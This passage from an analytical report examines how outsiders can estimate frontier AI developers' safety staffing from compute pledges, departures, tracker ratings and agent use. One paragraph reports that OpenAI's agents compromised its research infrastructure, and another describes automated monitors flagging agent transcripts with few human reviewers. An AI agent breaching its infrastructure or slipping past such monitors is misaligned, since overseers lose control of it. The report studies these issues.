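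The report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team also spread without the company's denial. The OECD's incident monitor published an AI-generated summary, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), that presents the dissolution as fact. The summary is dated 16 August, two days before The Next Web added the denial to its article. A researcher who relied on the monitor would count the team as disbanded.

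### Why exits are easier to see than hires

Several people connected with safety left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Achiam. It also names three departing executives from other parts of the company, including the chief revenue officer. Although safety is a small part of OpenAI's workforce, four names out of seven don't show that its staff left at a higher rate than others, because Axios picked people its readers would care about and nobody published a list of less prominent departures. Whether Bakalar and Achiam count as safety staff is also debatable.

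One departure can produce many articles. WIRED first reported that Heidecke was leaving, and ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), The Next Web and Gizmodo then published articles based on that report. Counting news results for "OpenAI safety departure" would therefore overstate the number of departures. The same coverage named Jain as Heidecke's interim replacement, so the job had not disappeared.

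New hires attract much less attention than departures. Suppose a safety group of 200 people loses 30 and hires 50 in a year. Ten of the people who leave are prominent enough for the press to report, but only two of the new hires are. Even if every report is accurate, a reader who follows the news will see ten exits and two hires and conclude that the group has shrunk by eight, when it has grown by 20.

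Job adverts give an incomplete picture of hiring because companies fill many posts without waiting for applications. Ashby, a recruitment software company, found that technical jobs with "AI" in the title go less often than other technical jobs to applicants or people referred by employees, and more often to people whom companies find through agencies or approach directly. Companies may still advertise these jobs, but Lindsay cautions that public adverts miss posts filled through back channels. Experienced safety researchers are few, so developers may well hire some of them this way.

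Moves within a company are the hardest to see. In 2024 OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the founding head of its Preparedness team, and the press learned of it about a week after staff did (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). A later head of the team also changed jobs inside the company, and Obsolete found out weeks afterwards from LinkedIn. If outsiders can take weeks to notice that the person in charge of catastrophic risk has moved, they are unlikely to notice when an ordinary evaluator joins a product team. Moves into safety work are also hard to see, because OpenAI could transfer 30 engineers without posting an advert or losing anyone.

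What departing staff say is often more useful than how many leave. When Leike resigned, he complained publicly that his team had been struggling to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of what the company had secured. A headcount would not have revealed this problem, because the researchers who couldn't run their experiments were still in their jobs.

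## Do pledges of computing power and money show more than headcounts?

Leike's complaint about OpenAI's treatment of his team was about computing power (compute), not staff. Compute comes from specialised chips called GPUs, and developers never have as many as their researchers want. Alignment researchers need chips to train the models they experiment on. Evaluators need them to test new models on thousands of tasks, and automated monitors use them every time they check an agent's work. Developers could instead use the same chips to train the next model or serve paying customers.

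A company's allocation of compute is some evidence of what it will give up for safety. Hiring one more alignment researcher costs a salary and hardly slows anybody else down, but giving that researcher 1,000 chips for a month means that another team has to wait to use those chips.

### What did OpenAI promise in 2023?

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The new Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

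OpenAI's 20% pledge covered only compute it had secured by July 2023. The compute was not reserved for the Superalignment team. OpenAI called that team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so their alignment work could count towards the 20%. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT was separate.

OpenAI didn't explain how it would spread the pledged compute over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said its members never found out either. The pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

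Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year, and its total supply then doubled every year. OpenAI would have 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, or 1,500 altogether.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of year 1 | Share of year 2 | Share of year 3 | Share of year 4 | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
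| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all of OpenAI's compute would have expected 300 units over the four years, but OpenAI could have argued that it owed 80, or only 20.

The doubling rate is invented, but rapid growth is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. If OpenAI's supply had tripled every year instead of doubling, even the most generous reading in the table would have been 0.7% of its compute by the fourth year.

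The pledge could have taken a larger share of OpenAI's running compute at the start, because "secured" compute may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If only half of the 100 units were available in the first year, 20 units would have been 40% of the compute running then.

### Did OpenAI deliver the compute?

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's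 requests for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted with other directors to fire Altman, who then returned. By their account, the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would suggest that OpenAI never properly budgeted for its pledge.

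Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's public criticism by saying that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach with more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. A company that followed this approach might use more compute for assurance and less for the research that the pledge was meant to support. In Kahn's account of their response, they didn't say how much compute the team had received.

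These accounts are good evidence that the team was short of compute. Several anonymous sources described the same refusals, and Leike said much the same under his own name, although some of the sources probably had grievances. The accounts are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as worded, because people close to one team might not know how much compute other teams used for alignment. The four-year pledge also runs until July 2027. If most of the compute was meant for the final year, OpenAI could still technically keep its promise, even though it dissolved the team in 2024.

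To check OpenAI's pledge, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute the company had secured by July 2023, how much it then used for aligning superintelligence, and how it planned to divide the total between years. OpenAI published none of this. Former employees who knew some of the answers had a financial reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

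Outsiders can now estimate the total compute that some large developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation estimates the compute that five of them use for research and for inference (running finished models). The estimates don't show how much of the research compute goes to safety.

The shortage was not visible in the team's size. The team still had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, according to Kahn, up from about 20 people some months earlier.

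### The one published safety share

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by publishing a figure for the compute it actually used. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

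The 6% is a share of research and development compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety's share of the total was about 3%. Anthropic's share prospectus shows $8.95 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If half of that paid for research, and safety used 6% of that half throughout, safety compute cost about $270 million in six months.

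Anthropic warns against treating the 6% as a measure of its overall safety effort. The company says that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This claim is plausible, though it also suits a company with a low figure. An interpretability researcher, for example, can learn a lot from a model that someone else has already trained.

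Combining compute shares with staff shares still doesn't show whether safety researchers have enough compute. If they are 10% of a company's researchers and use 6% of its research compute, the average safety researcher has about 57% as much compute as the average researcher elsewhere in the company. That may be all they need, or they may be waiting for chips, as the Superalignment team did. A record of how many compute requests the company refused, and from which teams, would distinguish the two cases much better than either percentage.

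One week is also a very short period, as OpenAI's experience that summer shows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and restricted the system it used for training. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments with its Astra class of models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. A snapshot from that period could have shown an unusually high safety share, partly because other work with Astra had stopped.

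On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Astra's compute use fell by another 59% in a week, while the compute for other models rose by 17%, making up about 85% of the difference. For these percentages to be consistent, Astra must have had about a quarter of the total before the fall, so out of every 100 units it lost about 15 and other models gained about 13. OpenAI gave something up by restricting its most capable model, but hardly any of the chips went unused. An outsider who saw only the fall in Astra's compute would greatly overestimate how much OpenAI gave up.

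Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked the 6%. The company plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal systems and have them monitor figures like this one, but the public may not see their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could give the same reason for withholding a detailed breakdown of its compute.

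### Who would pay for a larger share?

Several proposals would replace voluntary pledges with minimum shares of compute. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, has proposed one minimum for safety research that outsiders can inspect and another for serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research.

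An outsider can't tell from a rising safety share of research compute whether capabilities research lost any. Say a company gives 50 units of compute to customers, 47 to capabilities research and 3 to safety, so that safety has 6% of the research compute. If the company moves seven units from customers to safety, that share almost triples to 17.5%, but capabilities research still has its 47 units. Customers bear the whole loss, through slower service or higher prices.

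In Gan's economic model, that isn't necessarily a bad outcome. Under its baseline assumptions, taking compute from customers early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a company could reduce risk considerably without slowing its capabilities work. In that case, safety compute and willingness to slow down are different things to measure.

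Any minimum share would also give companies a reason to relabel work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job that runs on their chips, including its chip-hours and details such as the type of work, the user and the model. The company would classify the research as capabilities or other work and publish the totals. In their example log, a safeguards team's misuse filter appears under "monitoring", so such a log could separate some assurance work from safety research.

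Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for loopholes. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check their main example, in which capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, but much less useful for checking a safety share like Anthropic's. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, the error could exceed all the compute Anthropic reported using for safety.

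### Pledges and targets in money

Money is a useful measure because it counts spending on salaries, chips and outside testers in one unit. In 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with many co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

A developer could not get near that target by hiring alone. A company might have a research budget of $10 billion, with $7 billion for compute, $2 billion for staff and $1 billion for everything else. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff spending, it receives $720 million, or 7.2% of the budget. If the company then moved all its researchers into safety but left the compute where it was, safety's share would reach only about 24%. A developer that spends most of its budget on chips would therefore have to meet a one-third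 target mainly by giving safety more compute.

Bengio and colleagues' target covers ethical use as well as safety, so a company could count work on bias or privacy that is neither assurance work nor safety research in the narrow sense.

The largest pledge of money connected with OpenAI is weak evidence about its staffing. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which roughly means technical defences that help society cope with AI's risks. It did not say how much would go to each. The Foundation could spend billions on resilience through grants to universities and nonprofits without adding one evaluator at OpenAI. Those grants might do more good than extra staff, but they shouldn't count towards the company's safety share.

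### What does a headcount mean when agents do the research?

AI agents now do a substantial part of the research at frontier developers, and no staff count includes them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

The company updated its figures on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report, subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results:

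| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily AI use by the median researcher, at list prices | Just over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

At $2,400 a day, the total over 250 working days is $600,000 a year, more than twice the top salary Anthropic offered its policy manager for chemical weapons. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the list price, but two safety teams of 20 people could have very different resources if only one had this much access to agents.

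By October the agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. That total includes failed runs as well as successful ones, so it doesn't mean each researcher gained the equivalent of 5.7 colleagues. A survey in the same report suggests a smaller gain. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they are right, six people with agents can do about as much as ten without them, which makes each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, and respondents may have overestimated how well they would manage with fewer colleagues.

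Researchers changed the mix of tasks they delegated, so part of the rise in success rates may come from choosing tasks that suit agents.

Neither OpenAI report appears to separate safety teams from other teams in its published figures. In September OpenAI defined a "researcher" as any member of its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It also merged its safety and research teams that year, so some safety staff may be in the averages. Outsiders can't tell whether an alignment researcher uses as much AI as a colleague who works on training.

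If AI agents raise the output of safety and capabilities researchers by different amounts, the balance of work between them could change while the headcount stays the same. At a company with 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, safety has 10% of the research staff. If agents double the output of the capabilities researchers but raise that of the safety researchers by only half, safety's share of the work falls from 10% to 7.7%. If agents double capabilities output but triple safety output, safety's share rises to 14.3%.

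Agents may well help some kinds of safety work more than others. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Testing whether a model can break into a network gives a fairly clear result, and an agent can repeat the test many times. 
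Deciding whether a safety case is convincing lacks such a clear result, so it may continue to depend on experienced people.

Within assurance work, the change is easiest to see in monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to human reviewers. Reading every flagged transcript would take more than 400 full-time staff at ten minutes each, while reviewing the 50 escalated cases would take a little over one at an hour each. Another system checks actions before the agents carry them out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

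Relying on so few human checks could be a weakness. Reviewers read 50 cases out of 100,000, or one in 2,000, and depend on an automated system to choose the right ones. If the company added ten people to read more escalated cases, they would still miss dangerous transcripts that the system never flagged. Some of the ten would need to look for the system's mistakes instead.

Agents can replace human checkers, but they can also create extra work for them. On 7 October, a day after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. An agent that produces safety evaluations could make similar mistakes, and there isn't always a proof checker to expose them. If the number of evaluations grows tenfold while the number of people who can judge them stays the same, each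 person has a tenth of the time for each evaluation. Even an accurate headcount would be hard to interpret without knowing how much work each person has to approve.

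## How reliable are the proxies when taken together?

No single proxy gives a trustworthy count of a developer's safety and assurance staff. Relying on what several proxies agree on works if they err for separate reasons, because some of their errors then cancel out, but it works much less well if they share sources or tend to err in the same direction.

| Proxy | What it observes | Likely direction of error | Can anyone verify it? | Could a company improve it without more assurance work? |
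|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ratings | Promises in safety frameworks | Too low for companies that do more than they promise, too high for those that do less | Anyone can check the wording, but not the practice | Very easily, by rewriting the framework |
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | Documents, papers, test results and news | Too low for secretive companies | Partly | Easily, by publishing more |
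| Survey answers about teams | The teams a company chooses to list | Probably too high for assurance, since many listed teams do other work | Only the company | Easily, by listing more teams |
| Counts from profiles and author lists | Job titles and names | Usually too low | Partly, name by name | Fairly easily, by changing titles |
| Statements by insiders | Staff who fit the speaker's definition of safety | Too high from the company's side, perhaps too low from critics | A court or regulator could | Easily, by defining safety broadly |
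| Safety's share of publications | Research the company releases | Too high, because much capabilities research stays secret | Anyone can recount the papers | Easily, by releasing fewer capabilities papers |
| Job adverts | Posts the company wants to fill | Too high for growth, because some hires replace leavers | Anyone can see the adverts, but only the company knows whom it hired | Easily, by leaving adverts up |
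| Reported departures | Prominent people who leave | Exaggerates losses | Journalists can confirm names | To some extent, by keeping exits quiet |
| Safety's share of compute | Chip time the company classifies as safety | Probably too low as a measure of staff effort | The company and any evaluators it lets in | Easily, by reclassifying jobs |

Some of these errors run in opposite directions, but averaging the results wouldn't remove them. For OpenAI, McAleese's 15 and Kolter's 200 average about 108, but that number doesn't estimate anything because the two men were counting different groups.

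Outsiders can usually confirm that a document or advert exists, but rarely how many people are behind it. External audits could change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to personnel records could check several rows of the table at once, if the audit covers staffing and the company lets the auditor publish the result.

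### Why agreement among the trackers is weak support

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and xAI well below them, but their ratings are not independent. For the Index's Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence it had collected. For technical safety research, the institute started with AI Lab Watch's list of publications, which ran to July 2025, and added newer papers and more companies. SaferAI has also used evidence from AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the claim that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework.

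The institute's own reviewers did all the scoring, so its grades aren't copies of SaferAI's percentages. But if SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the reviewers could easily miss it too. All three trackers also rely on the same company documents, so a misleading document can skew all three assessments.

Sometimes the same answer appears in several sources. Z.ai's figure of "10+" technical staff appears in its survey response and again in the grading sheet on safety frameworks, under risk culture. Reviewers then raised Z.ai's grade slightly for having a dedicated team. The survey response, the grading sheet and the grade therefore amount to one piece of evidence for a safety team, because all three rest on Z.ai's own answer.

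Headcounts and publication lists can overlap in the same way. The institute's extended list has 46 safety publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and nine from Meta. McAleese's estimates of technical safety staff put the four companies in the same order, at 40, 30, 15 and five. McAleese partly used each organisation's output to guess its staff, so the matching order is not independent confirmation.

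A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *n* trackers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as reliable as that of

**n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

independent trackers. With three trackers and no correlation, the answer is 3. With a correlation of 0.7, it is 3/2.4, or 1.25, so the second and third trackers together add only a quarter of what one independent tracker would. The 0.7 is an assumption. Nobody can measure the real figure without knowing the true quality of each company's safety work.

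### How well do the rankings match?

The Index and SaferAI both cover five of the leading developers, and two pairs of results can be compared. The first pair is the institute's Summer 2025 scores, published on 17 July 2025, and the new ratings that SaferAI released the same day, according to Semafor. The second is the Summer 2026 Index and the study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI's later study |
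|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

(Ranks among these five companies only.)

In the later comparison, the trackers rank nine of the ten pairs of companies in the same order, and their rank correlation is 0.9. Only five of the 120 ways to order five companies would match the Index that closely, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. In July 2025, they agreed on eight pairs, with a correlation of 0.7. Most of the disagreement concerned Meta, which came third in SaferAI's ratings and last of the five in the Index.

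Stelling and colleagues say their method favours Meta over Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments to model risks and monitor released systems, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the Index also use evidence such as research output and model cards, on which Google DeepMind does better. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments complement each other because they measure different things. That is a fair defence of each tracker, but for the same reason their scores can't be averaged as if they were repeated measurements of one quantity.

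Even the later comparison is inexact. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, but the Index reviewers read the April 2026 version. Google DeepMind and Meta also updated their frameworks that April, so changes in the documents could explain part of any disagreement.

Middle positions in the Index are also fragile because the scores are so close. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, five companies were within 0.19 points of each other, from xAI in fourth with 1.17 to Alibaba Cloud in eighth with 0.98. Z.ai led Meta by 0.02. If one of five reviewers grading a domain gives a company a C instead of a D, the company's overall score rises by about 0.03, which would have been enough to put Meta ahead of Z.ai. The top three places are much steadier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind finished in that order in all three editions from July 2025 onward, though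 this is probably partly because the panel stayed largely the same.

Evidence that doesn't come from company documents would be a better check. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests models directly. It combines four public evaluations with a new one, and measures whether models refuse harmful requests, even under common adversarial techniques, while still answering harmless ones. A developer can't improve its score by publishing a policy, but a few safeguards engineers might be able to improve it by training the model to refuse better, so the score would still be weak evidence of staffing levels.

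The AI Safety Index's "current harms" domain, which relies partly on tests of this kind, ranks the companies differently. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, above Meta's D-, although Meta beat both on safety frameworks. Meta's grade partly reflects reported harm to children, so the tests don't explain the whole reversal. Among the five companies that SaferAI also covers, no pair changed places, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied. The gap between Anthropic and xAI therefore appears in test results and incident records as well as in paperwork.

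### What happens when the true share is small?

Most of a frontier developer's employees don't work on safety, so even a low rate of wrongly included people can distort a count. Let *a* be the fraction of real safety staff whom an outsider correctly includes, and *b* the fraction of everyone else whom the outsider includes by mistake. The observed share is then *a* times the true share, plus *b* times the rest of the workforce. Rearranging gives:

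**true share = (observed share − b) / (a − b)**

Olson's count of four developers gives an observed safety staff share of 3.4%, or about 374 people out of 11,000. Suppose the count included 60% of the real safety staff.

| | b = 0.5% | b = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True safety share of all staff | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Real safety staff | 536 | 265 |
| Real safety staff in the count | 322 | 159 |
| Other employees in the count | 52 | 215 |
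| Total in the count | 374 | 374 |

The same 3.4% could therefore be too low or too high. If *b* is 2%, more than half the people in the count don't work on safety. Both *a* and *b* are assumptions. Because Olson's method is undisclosed, outsiders have no good way to choose between the two columns.

Errors in *b* matter far more than errors in *a* because they apply to a much larger group. Raising *b* by one percentage point adds more than 100 people to the count, while raising *a* by one point adds three to five. Removing engineers with misleading profiles is therefore probably a better use of time than searching for the last few alignment researchers. If *b* were above 3.4%, the formula would give a negative share, which would show that at least one assumption was wrong.

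A developer could narrow the range considerably by saying how many of 100 names, chosen at random from an outsider's list, worked on safety. The count would be about 86 under the first assumption and 43 under the second. The developer wouldn't have to publish any names.

An outsider can estimate how many safety staff a list misses by comparing it with a second source. Suppose profiles identify 100 safety staff and author lists identify 60, with 40 people on both. The profiles include two thirds of the people on the author lists (40 out of 60), so if they include the same share of all safety staff, the total is about 150. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. But it assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other, and researchers who publish a lot probably also have informative profiles. The true total would then be above 150. An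 evaluator who never publishes and has the title "member of technical staff" could be missing from both lists.

### Renamed staff and hidden staff

None of the three trackers grades the number of staff yet, so developers have had little to gain from inflating it. A required safety share, or a headcount indicator in the Index, would give them a reason to change how they produce the number.

The easiest response is to change job titles. If a company's true safety share is 4%, and an outsider correctly finds 60% of the safety staff and wrongly includes 0.5% of everyone else, the observed share is 2.9%. If the company then adds "safety" to some product engineers' titles and *b*, the share of other staff wrongly included, rises to 1.5%, the observed share grows by a third to 3.8%, although nobody's work has changed.

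Transfers between teams are harder to judge. A company might move 20 engineers from a product group to a safety team without changing their work, which only relabels them. But the transfer could lead to more testing if their new manager can keep them from being pulled back onto product deadlines. An outsider who sees only the organisation chart can't tell which has happened.

Developers are just as free to choose how they divide and name their teams. In the 2026 survey, Meta listed a single team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, while OpenAI listed preparedness, alignment evaluations and dangerous-capability evaluations separately. Anyone who counted teams would credit OpenAI with more safety work for the same functions, and Meta could close much of that gap by splitting its existing team into three.

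Meta's updated framework shows how a company can describe staffing without giving a number. It makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for ensuring that a Director of Alignment and Risk has enough "human, financial, and computational resources". Stelling and colleagues had found a comparable executive role only at Anthropic, so this wording would probably raise Meta's score on that criterion, regardless of how many people the director has. The role may well be a real improvement, because someone now has grounds to demand more staff.

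The proxies undercount staff when safety work is part of other jobs. Under Meta's framework, the relevant research or product teams review the risk that remains after safeguards, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba Cloud's safety work as split between the team that builds its Qwen models and the group's security team, and says that Z.ai builds some safety research into its products. Few of these people would have "safety" in their titles, and the institute's rule of counting each person by primary team would leave many of them out.

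Comparisons between companies can reverse when outsiders can identify more of the safety staff at one than at another. Suppose two developers each have a true safety share of 5%. One has a separate safety department, and outsiders find 80% of its safety staff. The other spreads the same work across its training and product teams, and outsiders find only 30%. If outsiders also wrongly count 0.5% of other employees at each company as safety staff, the observed shares are 4.5% and 2.0%. The second company's observed share is less than half the first's, and it could still be lower even if the second company's true share were higher.

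Embedded staff may know the product better than a separate department does, but they also answer to managers with a launch date to meet. A tracker could reasonably prefer the separate department because it is more independent, but headcount wouldn't support that judgement, which is about how the company organises its safety work.

### What have other fields measured?

Corporate sustainability ratings are probably the closest parallel. Several agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, mainly for investors. Like the AI trackers, they assess a broad quality from what companies disclose.

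ESG rating agencies' scores often disagree. *ESG In Corporate Filings* (2022) reports that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found correlations between agencies of 0.38 to 0.71, and that an earlier study found 0.31 to 0.53. It wrongly explains a correlation of 38% as two agencies giving a company a similar rating 38% of the time. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one agency's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's can account for, which is 14% for 0.38 and 50% for 0.71.

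*Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) compared four raters on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones share index. The highest correlation between any two raters was 0.504. The companies are large and closely watched, so a lack of attention is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The AI trackers' rank correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 are higher, but they cover only five companies, so changing two places in the ranking can alter the result a great deal. The trackers also share evidence. Their correlations therefore don't show that AI safety is easier to rate than sustainability.

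*Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) cites work by Berg and colleagues that traces disagreement between ESG ratings to scope, measurement and weighting. The AI trackers also differ in all three. The Index covers military use of AI, which SaferAI's framework ratings don't. SaferAI scores the tests developers promise, while the Index scores the tests they have completed, and only SaferAI fixes the weight of every criterion. The paper also notes that an agency's past scores can change when it updates its data or weights, so even comparing a single ESG rating over time needs care.

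More disclosure might not fix this. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* cites research which found that greater disclosure made ESG raters disagree more, because they interpreted the same outcomes differently. The same could happen with safety staffing. Two trackers could get different totals from the same list of teams, so the numbers would need to come with a common definition of safety staff.

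The ESG studies measure disagreement between ratings rather than error, because no true ESG score exists to compare the ratings with. But a company does have a true number of safety staff on a given day, once "safety staff" is defined, so researchers could test an outside count against it. The closest existing test compares McAleese's figure with Kolter's, but the two figures use different definitions, so they can't show how accurate an outside count is.

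Outside researchers could start with total staff, counting everyone whose online profile shows them working at Anthropic on 30 September 2026 and comparing the result with the company's own figure of about 5,300. If they found 4,240 people who really worked there, the profiles would cover about 80% of employees. This would test how many staff are visible, but not whether researchers can tell which of them work on safety.

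### Which questions can the proxies answer?

Even inaccurate counts can show which of two companies has more safety staff if the difference is large enough. If each count could be half or double the true number, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of four. McAleese's figures of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind are therefore too close to establish which company has more. Anthropic's 40 is ten times the four people xAI reported that summer, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic had more. The difference has to be larger when the numbers come from different counts, since two counts for OpenAI alone gave 15 and 200.

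Errors matter less when they affect every company equally. If an outsider misses 40% of the safety staff at every company and wrongly includes almost nobody, the totals are too low but the ratios between companies are right. A single count that uses one definition for every company is therefore more useful for comparing companies than for estimating the safety share of any of them.

The proxies are also reasonably good at showing that a function exists. A named team, a signed evaluation report or a job advert with specific duties is enough to show that a company does some of the work. It is harder to show that a function is absent. The institute's publication list has no safety papers from xAI or Z.ai, yet both companies told the institute that they had safety staff.

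The proxies are too imprecise to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has more evaluators, whether a developer's safety share is 3% or 5%, or how many FTEs it devotes to assurance. They also can't show whether a developer has enough staff for the risks they have to check, because even an exact headcount wouldn't show that.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, admits to not feeling "great about the numbers" and sensibly regards the site mostly as a collection of information. Asked why the site displays so many scores anyway, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing. A reader can use the scores to find the relevant documents quickly, then check whether any mention staff.

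## Is assurance work keeping pace with capabilities work?

Outsiders can't say whether a developer's safety share is 3% or 5%, but they need less information to tell whether it is rising. It rises only if safety staff grow faster than total staff. Each year,

**new safety share = old safety share × (1 + safety growth) / (1 + total growth)**

If safety staff make up 5% of a developer's total staff, and their number grows by 50% in a year while total staff grows by 80%, their share falls to 4.2%.

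Growth rates also avoid some of the errors that affect headcounts. An outsider who finds 60% of a company's safety staff every year will undercount them but still get the growth rate right. This stops working if the company reorganises its teams or starts using vaguer job titles, because the fraction the outsider finds will change.

### How fast are safety staff and total staff growing?

Total staff is easier to track than assurance staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or roughly 78% a year, but most of that growth came in the later years. Pasricha reported in The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, which appears to date from late 2023, that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees that February to 770. The company had therefore added only about 75 people between 2021 and early 2023, then doubled in less than a year.

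OpenAI plans to more than triple its Dublin staff to 350 in 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). A target for one office doesn't give a company-wide growth rate, and this one combines research, engineering and business operations.

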